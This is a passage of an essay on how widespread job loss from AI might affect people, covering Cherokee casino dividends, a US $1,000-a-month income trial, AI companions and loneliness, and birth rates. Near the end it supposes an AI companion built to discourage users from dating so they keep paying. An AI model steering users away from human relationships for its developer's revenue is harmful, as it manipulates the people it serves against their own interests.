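The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina in 1997 and has since shared part of the profits equally among its members, whether or not they work. In the early years, each received about $4,000 a year. Researchers had been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, about a quarter of them Native American, so they could compare the same families before and after the payments began.

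The psychologist Jane Costello and her team found that when the payments lifted families out of poverty, their children's behavioural problems fell to the level seen in children who had never been poor. Anxiety and depression hardly changed. The economist Randall Akee and colleagues found that in the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to children having about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also cut the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 per cent. Parents did not work noticeably less.

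But another study found that more Cherokee died in accidents during the months when the tribe paid out large sums. The casino also created jobs, which may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the results count against Carvalho's gloomier reading of indigenous history, because a people that had suffered under colonial rule received an unearned income and its children did better at school. But the money came from a business that the tribe itself owned, and the children could still expect education to lead to a job.

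### A thousand dollars a month

The largest American trial of a similar payment was less encouraging. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). From late 2020, two charities paid a randomly chosen 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years and paid the rest $50 a month. Their household income had averaged $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

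According to the paper's 2026 revision, people who received the larger sum worked one or two fewer hours a week than the others and earned about $1,800 a year less. Their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. They used the extra time mostly for leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They did not get significantly more education. They felt better in the first year, but the effect then disappeared.

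Miller, Rhodes and colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that the money greatly reduced recipients' stress and improved their access to food, but only briefly. After the first year, it had not improved their mental health, and it did not improve their physical health at all. Parents may have benefited more. According to OpenResearch, the nonprofit that ran the study, they spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

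The recipients had slightly more leisure and ended up about as happy and healthy as everyone else. The cash didn't transform their lives, and these results also don't show that free time makes people decline.

### Why short trials say little about permanent redundancy

Only 58 per cent of the people in the trial had jobs at the start, according to the American government's Pathways to Work review. But those without jobs still lived in a country where most adults worked, schools prepared their children for jobs, and employers were raising wages for low-paid staff. The recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years. They searched harder for work in the final year, which they would have had no reason to do if there were no work to find.

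A trial of this kind can measure what an extra $1,000 does for someone who still has reason to work, but not what happens when a teenager sees no point in qualifications or a town has gone 30 years without an employer. Those effects could take a generation to appear. The trial could also make life without work look worse than it would be, because people who stopped working during it had working friends who were busy all day and perhaps looked down on them. If everybody had free time, people might organise choirs, teams and building projects that one recipient in a working neighbourhood could not.

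The Cherokee payments are more informative in one way, since they are permanent and go to a whole community. A larger experiment would have to spend decades paying everyone in a town enough to live on, and even then young people could leave for jobs elsewhere.

### Company from machines

People without colleagues would need other company, and some young people already get it from AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, and about 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, which also found that over a third had an AI companion. Most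 of those found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives.

Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonely, or something else explains both.

The evidence about ordinary AI assistants is clearer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, although nearly a third of the participants did not answer the follow-up survey.

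The effect was small, and Zhao and colleagues found no change in general well-being. People also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Over four-fifths of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and hardly any of their conversations were about relationships, so AI might reduce human contact just by making people less useful to each other. If everyone were redundant, people would be much less useful to each other still, though they would also have far more time to see friends.

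### How redundancy might change the number of births

Birth rates are already low in most rich countries. At 2024 rates, women would have about 1.6 children each in the United States, 1.3 in the European Union, 1.15 in Japan and 0.75 in South Korea. Without immigration, a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. The world average has fallen from around 5 in the 1960s to about 2.2. At the South Korean rate, a generation of 100 people would have 36 children and 13 grandchildren, compared with 76 and 58 at the American rate.

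Demographers do not agree on why births have fallen. People have better contraception and settle down later, if at all. Women give up more pay when they leave work to have children, housing is expensive in many cities, and parents spend more time and money on each child. Many people also seem to want other things from life. In the United States, births have fallen since 2007, and economists have struggled to link the decline to any particular cost or policy.

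If careers are a large part of the explanation for low birth rates, ending them should raise births. A woman with a secure income and no job to lose could have a child at 23 without falling behind anyone, and machines could do much of the housework. But parents would still give up leisure to raise a child, and AI could make leisure more enjoyable than ever. In the $1,000 trial, people who worked less did not spend the extra time on childcare, and marriage and divorce showed no significant net change.

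Studies of how job loss affects births have mixed results. In Finland, women who lost their jobs in plant closures and mass layoffs had about three fewer children per hundred women, mostly because highly educated women had fewer. Men's job losses had no significant effect on the number of children, although they reduced family income more. The women who lost their jobs may have put off having children to rebuild their careers, but they would have no such reason to wait if careers had ended for everyone. In American regions with more industrial robots, births within marriage fell and births outside it rose, leaving the total about the same.

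Money might not help people marry and have children as much as expected either. Swedish men who won large lottery prizes were more likely to marry and had more children, but women who won did not have more children. If the men's money mainly made them more attractive than other men, giving everyone the same sum would not have this effect.

AI companions could reduce births by replacing partners. If one in ten people who would otherwise have had children chose an AI partner and had none, the American fertility rate would fall from about 1.6 to 1.44 children per woman, which is still higher than the European Union's rate today. To reach South Korea's level, more than half of future parents would have to make that choice. AI could also raise births by helping shy people find partners or making infertility easier to treat. The Gallup figures can't settle any of this, because they cover people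 aged 15 to 22 and don't show who will have children. A fall in births seems somewhat more likely than a rise, mainly because births are already falling in rich countries.

### When a shrinking population is a harm

Governments usually worry about low birth rates because fewer workers have to support more pensioners. This problem disappears if machines do the work. A smaller population would also leave more land and energy for each person, provided the owners didn't take it. So a country whose people had everything they needed, and wanted one child or none, would not obviously be worse off for shrinking. Some philosophers would still count the happy lives never lived as a loss, but few would force anyone to have children.

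People are harmed when they can't have the children they want. In a 2025 United Nations survey of 14 countries, 39 per cent of people said money had limited or would limit the size of their family. Redundancy could make this much worse if the state paid adults but gave them nothing extra for a child. A government or an owner who wanted fewer dependants could let support for children lag behind the cost of raising them and call the result a free choice, without having to kill or sterilise anyone. American farmers likewise got rid of most of their horses by not breeding replacements.

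Choices made under the influence of AI companions are harder to judge. If someone knows the alternatives and prefers an AI partner, others should respect that choice. But the choice is less free if the developer designed the companion to discourage dating because couples cancel their subscriptions. One practical test is to see what people do after a few months without the companion, as Zhao and colleagues did with ordinary assistants for two weeks.

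Low birth rates alone are unlikely to make humanity die out, because some groups keep having large families. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. If that continued for two centuries, there would be about 400 million of them, even if everyone else had dwindled. Many of their children would have to stay in the faith, as most do now. They would also need land to live on, and they could not keep growing if machines had outbid them for it.
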